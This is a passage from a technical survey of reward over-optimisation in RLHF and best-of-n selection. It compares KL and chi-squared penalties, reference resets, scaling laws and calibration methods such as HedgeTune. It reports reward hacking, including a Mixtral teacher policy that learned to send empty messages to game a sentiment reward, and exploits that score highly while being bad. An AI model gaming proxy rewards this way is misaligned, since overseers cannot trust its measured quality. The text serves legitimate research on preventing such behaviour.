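If the switch takes 20 bits to describe, the KL divergence is at most 14 nats over the rest of the agent's life, however long that is. D is small when the event and the reward are simple to describe. More training data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. So no practical amount of data would make a generous KL budget safe for this imitator.

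An experiment with Mixtral-8x7B tested for a similar effect in a real language model. One copy of the model played a student, and a policy was trained to play the teacher, with the original model as the reference. The teacher earned up to 1 point for each student reply, depending on how positive a sentiment classifier judged it to be. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The policy was built so that its total KL divergence from the reference could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation, so there was no β to choose.

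The trained teachers learned to send empty messages. An empty student reply counted as neutral and scored half a point, and sending empty messages left room for many more replies. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, when the policy established this pattern. After that, the reference model also assigned high probability to empty messages, so each further one added little divergence.

When GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts, it preferred the untrained model's teacher to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time. It preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat teacher 82.3% of the time. Lengthening the conversations without raising the total KL budget left empty messages about as frequent under the 10-nat budget and made them more frequent under the 20-nat budget. A low KL divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave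 well in a long conversation.

A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to always do what the reference does once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that teachers in real conversations stay silent that often, so the policy was probably further from human behaviour than from the imitator. They did not measure its distance from human behaviour directly. The experiment supports their claim that optimisation can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator has not ruled out, although the behaviour here was bad rather than catastrophic. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are generally simple, and Mixtral is not the ideal Bayesian imitator in their theorem.

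One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted agent and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero, and no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability, the system asks a person for help. If the set includes the true hypothesis, a policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the trusted agent.

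The requests for help become rare over time, but nobody has a practical way to build this imitator for a language model. An ensemble of models could approximate the set of hypotheses, though Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend using one where a mistake could be catastrophic. Staying close to human behaviour may also keep the system from far surpassing people.

### Resetting the reference each round

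Researchers sometimes replace the reference with a recent version of the policy during long training runs. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that the KL term can dominate the objective as training continues, making the policy's updates smaller. Resetting the reference brings the KL term back to zero and lets the policy keep improving.

If each round reaches its exact optimum, resetting is equivalent to lowering the temperature. The first round gives π₁ ∝ π₀·exp(r̂/β), where π₀ is the original reference. The second multiplies by the same factor again, so after i rounds

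πᵢ ∝ π₀·exp(i·r̂/β).

This is the Gibbs distribution for the original reference at temperature β/i. In the earlier three-outcome example, five rounds at β = 5 have the following effect.

| Round | KL from that round's reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) | Probability of an exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.07% | 0.138 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.057 | 0.48% | 0.173 |
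| 3 | 0.047 | 0.26 | 3.2% | 0.102 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.35 | 17.6% | −0.588 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 4.77 | 57.3% | −2.675 |

A developer who monitored only the divergence from the current reference would see at most 0.40 nats in any round, although the policy had moved 4.77 nats in total. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, therefore recommends keeping the original reference and either raising β or stopping earlier. According to the guide, resets about every 100 steps are safe only for algorithms designed around a moving reference.

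In practice, resets can still help. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that resets improved results on the Reddit summarisation task and produced policies whose outputs the reward model judged more accurately. The paper argues that resets guide training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy barely affect the score. If true quality varies smoothly, a score that jumps between similar answers must be wrong for at least one of them, so avoiding sharp peaks avoids some errors. The paper's proof assumes continuous actions instead of text, and it doesn't cover a reward model that is consistently wrong across a flat region, such as one that always prefers longer answers.

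In a related finding, Gao and colleagues observed that PPO's built-in penalty on moving away from a recent policy appeared to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty on moving away from the original model, though they did not know why. Both findings suggest that the path taken during training affects the result. The equivalence with a lower temperature does not account for this because it assumes that every round reaches its optimum.

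Developers can also retrain the reward model between rounds of RLHF. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that, in the simulated benchmark AlpacaFarm, over-optimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. Restarting each round from the base policy was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that started from other points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

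The three-outcome example shows why recovery can be slow if the exploited policy becomes the new reference. Suppose that, after the fifth round, developers obtain a perfect reward model and train for one more round at β = 5. Exploits would still make up 31% of outputs, because the new reference produces them 57% of the time. Training from the original reference with the same reward model and β would produce an exploit only about once in 28,000 outputs.

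## Do experiments show a temperature at which over-optimisation is avoided?

Experiments often find a strength of optimisation at which the true reward peaks, and a soft method set to that strength avoids the decline that follows. But researchers have mostly found the peak by measuring the true reward at many settings, using a larger reward model or a language-model judge in place of human raters. With some proxies the true reward falls from the start, so no temperature helps.

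### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward, because human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. Then they optimised language models against these proxies, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO.

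The average gold score followed a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(a − b·ln d)

The initial policy's score is zero, and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. (They are α and β in the paper, where β is not a temperature.) The formulas peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning, so a larger b means an earlier decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the initial policy, where its slope is infinite.

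Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, even large proxies predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance.

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight in one set of runs, where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. A heavier penalty made the policy settle closer to the initial model, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. A heavy enough penalty therefore stopped the policy before the gold score declined, but stopping an unpenalised run early, at the same KL divergence, would have done equally well.

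The penalised runs earned more proxy reward than the unpenalised runs at the same KL divergence, which is what the objective optimises for. Their gold scores were no higher, so the extra proxy reward was all error. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits each update, so even the unpenalised runs were somewhat constrained.

The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for human judgement. It has the same architecture as the proxies and may share some of their mistakes, and the experiment leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what the designers want. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

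### Later replications

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. As a substitute for the true reward, it used how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the win rate at each KL divergence, but it didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

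Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They tested best-of-n and policy tilting, which reweights the reference to produce the Gibbs distribution. Their scaling law, derived from an information-theoretic upper bound, explained 97–99% of the variation in performance and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. It held for both procedures and across different model sizes and noise levels. They note that performance can level off or decline past a certain KL divergence.

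These replications support the general shape of the curve, but they also use models as judges. They make the peak easier to predict once someone has measured part of the curve, which requires the true reward.

### Soft best-of-n with strong and weak proxies

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, studied soft best-of-n with N draws and inverse temperature λ (β in their notation). They first replaced every score with its percentile among the reference's outputs for the same prompt, so all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

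Their analysis implies a cap on the density ratio. No output can become more than

N / (1 + (N − 1)·exp(−λ))

times as likely as it was under the reference. With 256 draws, the cap is 7.2 at λ = 2 and 236 at λ = 8, compared with 256 for ordinary best-of-n. The quantilizer's bound on expected harm applies with this cap in place of 1/q, so λ = 2 gives a much stronger guarantee than best-of-n, but λ = 8 gives almost the same one.

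Aminian and colleagues also bound the regret of soft best-of-n, measured against the best possible answer instead of the best policy under a KL penalty:

regret ≤ √ε·(√Ĉ + √C*) + √(2·ln(1 + (Ĉ − 1)/N)) + ln(C*)/λ.

Here C* is one divided by the reference's probability of giving a truly best answer, and Ĉ is the same for the proxy's top-scoring answers. The error term is

ε = (1/λ)·ln E_ref[exp(λ·(r* − r̂)²)].

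When λ is near zero, ε is close to the average squared error, and as λ grows, ε approaches the largest squared error on any output. The first term of the bound therefore grows with λ while the last term shrinks, so an intermediate λ can give the best bound. If the proxy is perfect, the first term is zero and ordinary best-of-n has the better bound.

In the numerical example, the regret bound is too loose to be informative. The reference model gives a best answer 5% of the time, N is 256 and the proxy misjudges 5% of outputs. The bound is lowest at λ ≈ 1.9, where it equals 5.2, compared with 9.3 for best-of-n. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret can't exceed 1, and neither bound rules out the worst possible outcome. Comparing the bounds therefore doesn't show which method has lower regret.

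Aminian and colleagues used Olmo-2 1B to answer prompts from the Attaq dataset, which are designed to elicit harmful responses. They selected answers using either a strong proxy reward model (ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters) or a weak one (Beaver, 7 billion), and GPT-4o rated how harmless the chosen answers were. With the weak proxy, best-of-n gave worse answers at large n, and softening the choice reduced this decline.

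Softening can have recovered only a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1, because the plotted scores with the weak proxy stay between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. The plotted scores with the strong proxy reach about 0.85, so a better reward model mattered far more than the temperature. The judge may also have added noise, because its printed instructions define ratings of 0, 1 and 2 but then call for a 1, 2 or 3. Aminian and colleagues chose λ by trying a range of values and left cross-validation to future work.

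### The hacking threshold and HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues call the setting at which the true reward peaks the hacking threshold. They looked for this threshold in best-of-n, soft best-of-n and a new method, best-of-Poisson.

Best-of-Poisson first draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. For an output at percentile x, averaging best-of-n's density ratio, n·x^(n−1), over the random n gives

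(μx + 1)·exp(μ(x − 1)).

This is close to the exponential weighting of a Gibbs distribution whose rewards are percentiles. At equal average proxy reward, the two distributions' KL divergences from the reference differ by less than 0.007 nats. Developers can therefore try many temperatures without training a new model for each. Because the approximation uses percentiles instead of raw scores, it doesn't reproduce a Gibbs distribution in which one exploit has an enormous score.

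To find the threshold, Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure called HedgeTune:

1. Collect a sample of outputs with both their proxy scores and their true rewards.
2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
3. Estimate how the average true reward changes as the setting increases. For soft best-of-n, this is the covariance between true reward and percentile within each batch of draws, averaged over batches.
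4. Find the setting at which this rate of change is zero.

In the HedgeTune paper's illustrative example, the true reward is proportional to x¹²·(1 − x), where x is the proxy score's percentile written as a fraction. The true reward therefore rises until about the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero. The average true reward of best-of-n rises from 0.19 with one draw to 0.68 with 12 or 13, then drops to 0.32 with 80. HedgeTune finds the peak because it is given the whole curve of true reward against percentile.

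Khalaf and colleagues then tested the methods on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They made the proxy correct except among the highest-scoring outputs, where they reversed its ranking. With the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n at the best λ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% once n reached roughly 50. The experiment built in the kind of proxy error that softness handles best.

A more realistic experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers to each. The proxies were small Pythia models with 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons from a larger reward model. In half of the datasets, 25% of the labels were deliberately noisy. The results varied:

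- In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak as best-of-n and stayed nearly level as n increased.
- In others, it fell from the first extra draw, so the best choice was λ = 0, which leaves the reference unchanged.
- In a few, it fell or stayed flat over a wide range of n and then rose suddenly, a pattern the paper calls "reward grokking".

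In the first group, softness helped mainly by removing the need to choose n carefully. Best-of-n with the right n did as well as the soft method, and finding the best setting for either one required true rewards.

HedgeTune needs true rewards, though not access to the language model's probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating it once with a stronger reward model or a language-model judge. This protects only against errors the judge doesn't share. If the proxy and the judge both overrate long answers, padding would raise the measured reward and HedgeTune would select a higher λ. HedgeTune is also less dependable for soft best-of-n than for the other two methods, because the paper's guarantee of a single turning point doesn't cover soft best-of-n and the standard estimates were numerically unstable.

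### Calibrating on 200 labelled questions

Wang and colleagues show that calibration can work with few labels when success is common and easy to check. For each of 200 questions with known answers, their method samples candidate solutions and calculates the probability that soft selection would pick a correct one. It then adjusts the weight on each model's score to raise the average probability. An optional penalty on large weights keeps the selection from becoming fully greedy. After calibration, the weights stay fixed and the method needs no more known answers.

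Wang and colleagues tested the weights on questions they had not used for calibration, 1,119 in mathematics and 4,041 in science, so the gains over a single draw described earlier are better evidence for calibration than results at settings tuned on the same data. Their method also adjusts the temperature of the reference model itself. In the science experiment, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 63.4% of questions correctly when sampled normally and 66.1% when it always gave its most probable answer, so staying close to the reference's own randomness also reduced accuracy. They say that fixing the reference's temperature and requiring λ to be non-negative makes their method essentially HedgeTune.

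A sample of 200 outputs from the reference would probably contain no rare exploits, so designers would learn more by generating and labelling 200 new outputs at each setting. The table shows how this would work in the earlier three-outcome example. Its last column gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the actual one.

| λ | Average true reward | Exploits among outputs | Chance that 200 outputs include an exploit | Standard error |
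|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.099 | 0.01% | 2% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.138 | 0.07% | 13% | 0.03 |
| 0.43 | 0.174 | 0.64% | 73% | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.102 | 3.2% | 99.8% | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.588 | 17.6% | over 99.9% | 0.15 |

With 200 labels per setting, designers would easily detect the collapse at λ = 0.8, but they couldn't reliably tell the peak from the settings on either side. They could raise λ in small steps and stop when labelled quality clearly drops, as long as the exploits generated during testing do no damage.

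Calibrating the temperature also fails when exploits and correct answers receive the same score, because no temperature changes the share of exploits among these answers. *Wrong the Same Way* proves that this share also stays constant throughout training if each update multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, so stopping such training early would not help either.

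### A stopping point with a proof

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use a bound on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward instead of measuring the true reward. They describe a policy by a list of numbers for how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The policy's average reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, so each reward function has a direction in which the average rises fastest. They measure the difference between the proxy and the true reward by the angle θ between their directions.

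The set of lists that policies can achieve has flat sides. An optimiser that starts inside this set first moves straight in the proxy's direction. When it reaches a side, it has to slide along that side, and each later side turns it further from the proxy's direction. The true reward may start to fall after one of these turns.

Suppose the optimiser is now moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction is at most θ from the proxy's, so it is at most φ + θ from the direction of movement. The true reward is certain to rise as long as this sum is below 90 degrees, which is equivalent to

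cos φ > sin θ.

The left-hand side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, as a fraction of the largest possible gain. The rule is to stop when this fraction falls below sin θ. (The inequality is reversed in the paper's pseudocode but correct in its theorem.) If the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking during training, this stopping point also has the highest guaranteed true reward of any point on the path.

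Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small simulated environments, including grids, random networks of states and branching trees. The two soft methods they used were the entropy-regularised optimum and a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated long-run value divided by a temperature. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation strengthened, and the rule prevented the fall in every one of these cases.

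Stopping early was safe, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small. The rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. In four out of five experiments, there was no decline to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward.

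The researchers could calculate θ exactly because they had constructed both rewards, but a designer would have to estimate it. The rule stops too soon if the estimate is too high, but an estimate that is too low can lead to a result as bad as optimising without a rule.

For a system that makes a single choice, such as a whole answer to a prompt, cos θ is the correlation between proxy and true reward across all possible outputs, weighted equally. In this case, the rule is as follows.

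| Correlation | Angle θ | Stop when the gain per unit of distance falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 14% of the maximum |
| 0.9 | 26° | 44% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 71% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 87% |

This is a serious obstacle for language models because nearly all possible strings are nonsense, so a correlation measured on the reference's answers is weak evidence of the one the proof requires. Counting outputs equally can also make the rule far too cautious. If each kind of answer in the three-outcome example is a single output, the equally weighted correlation is −0.94. The rule would then forbid any optimisation, although mild optimisation raises the true reward from 0.10 to 0.17.

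### Does a tuned temperature carry over?

The most encouraging result comes from Gao and colleagues, who optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The larger policy started out better and gained less. A KL target found on a small model might therefore work on a larger one from the same family, although the experiment compared only two sizes. The same β may produce different KL divergences in models of different sizes, so the result does not support reusing a temperature.

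A KL target chosen for one optimisation method doesn't transfer to another. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did before the gold score peaked. Some of that movement may have changed the policy in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy reward, but reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak gold score.

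Changing the proxy reward model can move the peak a long way. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the KL divergence at the peak is exp(2a/b − 2). If a/b is 3, the peak is at 55 nats, and lowering b by 10% moves it to 106. A setting tuned for the old reward model would then stop optimisation much too early. If b rose instead, the same setting would allow over-optimisation.

Changing the proxy can also remove the peak in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the exact effect of two proxies on the same small set of outputs, with the same reference and true rewards. With the first proxy, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at λ = 20. With the second, it falls from the start, so the λ that is best for the first proxy would lower the true reward.

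Converting scores to percentiles removes differences in scale between proxies, but not differences in accuracy. Aminian and colleagues did this for every reward model, yet the non-zero values of λ they plotted still differ widely, from 8 to 256 with ArmoRM and from 0.1 to 1 with a reward model based on Tulu. At λ = 1, the highest-scoring draw is at most 2.7 times as likely to be picked as the lowest-scoring one, so the choice is close to random.

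The best setting also depends on the reference model. Wang and colleagues calibrated the same four scores on the same mathematics task, but used a different model to write the candidate solutions each time.

| Model that wrote the candidates | Weight on Gemma-3's score | Weight on Qwen2's score | Weight on Qwen3's score | Weight on Phi-3.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.04 | 2.55 | 10.2 | 33.9 |
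| Qwen2-1.5B | −9.44 | −2.36 | 1.94 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −3.55 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.65 | 6.81 | 6.12 | 8.82 |

The weight on Phi-3.5's score, which acts as an inverse temperature for that score, varies fourfold, and two of the other weights change sign. These differences may exaggerate the problem. The four scores probably overlap, so quite different weights could select similar answers. Using one model's weights with another's candidates would test this.

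Wang and colleagues' experiments show that a calibrated setting can work on held-out questions from the same benchmark. Making it work on a different mix of prompts is harder, because the best temperature for a set of prompts is a compromise between them. Suppose half of all prompts have the ordinary answers, good answers and exploits of the three-outcome example, and the other half have no exploits. The best shared setting, λ ≈ 0.52, gives an average true reward of 0.20, while separate settings for the two halves would give 0.59. If designers tuned λ only on prompts without exploits, they would choose the highest value available, and almost every answer to the other prompts would be an exploit.

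## Do other penalties protect better than KL?

Developers can change the penalty instead of tuning the temperature. The main alternative to KL is the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a policy favours outputs that the reference rarely produces. It suits learned rewards because fitting a reward model makes its average squared error small on the training data, and the chi-squared divergence limits how much larger the error can become under a new policy.

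### From squared error to chi-squared

The chi-squared divergence is the average squared deviation of the density ratio from 1:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²] = E_π[π/π_ref] − 1.

Write ε for the root-mean-square error of the proxy on the reference's outputs, so ε² = E_ref[(r̂ − r*)²]. The average error under a new policy equals E_ref[(π/π_ref)·(r̂ − r*)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

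|E_π[r̂ − r*]| ≤ √(1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)) · ε.

KL has no such relationship with squared error. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a policy makes one of them more likely.

| Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | KL (nats) | χ² | Error can grow by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.082 | 0.16 | 1.08 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.082 | 100 | 10 |

If the proxy overrates the one-in-a-million answer by 100 points and scores the other correctly, ε is 0.1. The policy in the second row then has an average error of 1 point, or ten times ε, although its KL divergence is no higher than that of the harmless policy in the first row.

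A small chi-squared divergence guarantees a small KL divergence, because KL is at most ln(1 + χ²), but the reverse is false. The most extreme policy in the heavy-tailed construction of Kwa and colleagues has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats from the reference but a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty would rule it out. The chi-squared bound on expected error still requires the error to have a finite variance.

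### A linear tilt with a cut-off

Suppose training maximises E_π[r̂] − (β/2)·χ²(π‖π_ref). The optimal policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − c)/β),

where the cut-off c makes the probabilities add up to one. Outputs that score below c get zero probability, and above it the density ratio rises in a straight line with the score. If scores span a range R, no output becomes more than 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference. For the KL penalty, the corresponding cap is exp(R/β).

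| R/β | Cap with KL | Cap with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 3 |
| 5 | 148 | 6 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 11 |

In the earlier three-outcome example, this difference matters a great deal.

| β | Exploits with KL | True reward with KL | Exploits with chi-squared | True reward with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.67% | 0.174 | 0.05% | 0.175 |
| 1 | 57% | −2.68 | 0.11% | 0.274 |
| 0.5 | 99.99% | −5.00 | 0.21% | 0.449 |
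| 0.2 | 100% | −5.00 | 0.50% | 0.970 |
| 0.01 | 100% | −5.00 | 8.1% | 0.515 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −5.00 | 80% | −3.80 |

The same β can give different strengths under the two penalties, so the rows can't be compared directly. But the best true reward is 0.97 with chi-squared and 0.174 with KL, and chi-squared with any β between about 0.006 and 2.3 beats the best KL setting. Over-optimisation still occurs when β is low enough.

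The linear tilt also makes the true reward easier to predict. For a single prompt, until the cut-off starts removing outputs, it is exactly

E_π[r*] = E_ref[r*] + Cov_ref(r*, r̂)/β.

Under a KL penalty, the covariance changes as the policy moves and can turn negative. But with this penalty it stays at its value under the reference, so if optimisation helps at first, it keeps helping at least until the cut-off takes effect. If that value is negative, optimisation does harm from the start with either penalty.

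### The coverage guarantee

The bound on error becomes a guarantee about regret if we compare the trained policy with another policy, whose coverage is C = 1 + χ². A lower C means that the reference represents that policy better. A policy that gives only one kind of answer, and keeps the reference's relative odds among those answers, has C = 1/p, where p is the reference's probability of giving that kind of answer.

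Let Ĉ be the trained policy's own value of C. The proxy may underrate the comparison policy by at most ε√C and overrate the trained policy by at most ε√Ĉ. Because the trained policy maximises the penalised objective, its proxy reward falls short of the comparison policy's by at most (β/2)(C − Ĉ). Adding these up gives

regret ≤ ε√C + (β/2)(C − Ĉ) + ε√Ĉ.

The term ε√Ĉ is where over-optimisation would appear, since Ĉ can be huge. But ε√Ĉ is never more than βĈ/2 + ε²/(2β), so the penalty cancels the part that grows with Ĉ. This leaves

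regret ≤ ε√C + βC/2 + ε²/(2β),

which equals 2ε√C when β = ε/√C. The approach is a form of pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning on fixed datasets: prefer options that would still look good if the uncertain estimates turned out to be too high.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a bound of this form. They also show that no penalty can give a much stronger guarantee in terms of squared error, because for any selection method, some combination of proxy and true reward makes the regret at least a quarter of ε√C.

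The guarantee can still be weak. In the three-outcome example, ε is 0.35, and a policy that gives only good answers has C ≈ 10 and earns a true reward of 1. When β is set for comparison with that policy, the guarantee only ensures a true reward of at least −1.2, although the actual true reward is 0.95. When the comparison is with the reference itself, C is 1 and the regret is at most 2ε. Designers can therefore be sure that a policy with a suitable β is not much worse than the reference, but they can't be sure that it is better.

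### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β·ln(π/π_ref) as the policy's implied reward. Their method, χPO, replaces this with

β·[π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref)],

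and clips large differences between the two answers' implied rewards. The change corresponds to a penalty that combines chi-squared and KL. The KL part is needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can set probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward of such an answer can't be recovered from its probability.

They prove that regret against any policy the reference covers well shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons. Known guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst coverage of any policy the network could represent. The proof assumes that the compared answers come from the reference, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the optimal policy, and that implied rewards are bounded. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the true reward, and this factor is about 22,000 when R is 5. Choosing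 the best β requires knowing C, and with a default β the bound grows with C instead of √C.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a reference policy that gives an answer worth 0.5 half the time. Two other answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, are so rare that the data may contain neither, and the reward model may then confuse them. If each appears once in 200 draws and the reward model swaps their values, the best KL temperature gives a true reward of 0.42 and the best chi-squared setting gives 0.49. The KL policy does much worse if β is slightly too low. At β = 0.1 it earns 0.20, while the chi-squared policy earns 0.48. The paper also constructs a more elaborate case in which no KL temperature works well.

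The χPO experiments trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with a baseline, and the figures below are average win rates over three training runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
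| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At its best setting, χPO does not beat DPO by more than the margin of error, but a badly chosen β or too much training harms it far less. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, because χPO adds the chi-squared term to the KL term at the same β, and its policies did stay closer to the reference in KL. χPO still deteriorated after four passes at β = 0.05. The experiment doesn't include DPO with β above 0.05, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from the penalty's shape rather than its strength.

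The guarantee also assumes that scores for individual responses can represent people's preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that if people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a reference policy that covers the best policy well isn't enough for any method to guarantee good results from a fixed dataset.

### Pessimism at inference time

The 2025 work applies the same penalty to best-of-n. A larger n raises both the chance of finding a good output and the chance of finding an exploit. In the worst case, the regret of ordinary best-of-n grows in proportion to ε√n. Even with the ideal n, it can shrink only as fast as ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible rate is ε. Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.001 gives a regret of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

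Huang and colleagues propose a procedure that controls the two effects separately:

1. Draw N outputs from the reference and score them.
2. Find the cut-off c at which max(0, (r̂ − c)/β) averages 1 over the sample.
3. Go through a set of draws in order, accepting each with probability proportional to that weight, and return the first one accepted.

The result approximates the chi-squared optimum using a number of draws roughly proportional to R/β, whereas sampling the Gibbs distribution the same way takes about exp(R/β). Once N is large enough, more draws can't lower the true reward below the level guaranteed for that β, though it may still fall towards that level if it started higher.

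The procedure was tested on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Phi-3-Mini wrote the answers, and four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters scored them. Each pair of figures gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sampled answer, first for pessimism and then for best-of-8,192.

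| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | +0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | +3.4 / +3.3 |
| Gemma (2B) | +5.6 / +4.1 | +14.3 / +7.6 | +18.4 / +15.4 |
| Llama (3B) | +12.0 / +12.1 | +24.5 / +25.4 | +41.5 / +41.7 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | +12.4 / +13.1 | +21.1 / +16.2 | +26.7 / +21.7 |

Pessimism beat best-of-n in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it uses the best β for each case but fixes n at a very large value. The clearest gap is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than a single draw, and pessimism avoided that loss but gained almost nothing. Answers in these tasks are either right or wrong, and the paper's theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal in that setting.

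### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy reward by correlation instead of squared error. Its correlation with the true reward, ρ, must be positive over the situations a base policy encounters and the actions it takes. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A policy that has passed its peak in true reward but still earns more than the base policy is therefore over-optimised, but it is not reward hacking by this definition.

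Measure each reward's gain over the base policy in its own standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ)·[proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)].

The proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the part of the standardised proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which has variance 1 − ρ². When the correlation ρ is higher, a weaker penalty is enough. In the three-outcome example, ρ is 0.95, and at β = 0.2 the bound guarantees a true reward of about 0.76, compared with 0.127 for the best guarantee from the KL bound.

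However, this guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of ρ. A sample of 1,000 reference outputs would probably contain no exploits. The proxy is exactly twice the true reward on all other outputs, so the measured correlation would be 1, the formula would set the penalty to zero, and the policy would produce only exploits.

The bound also can't always be raised above zero. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any ρ between 0 and 1, there are problems where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. In one of their examples, most of the variation in the proxy reward comes from the starting situation, which a policy can't change.

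### Penalising visited states

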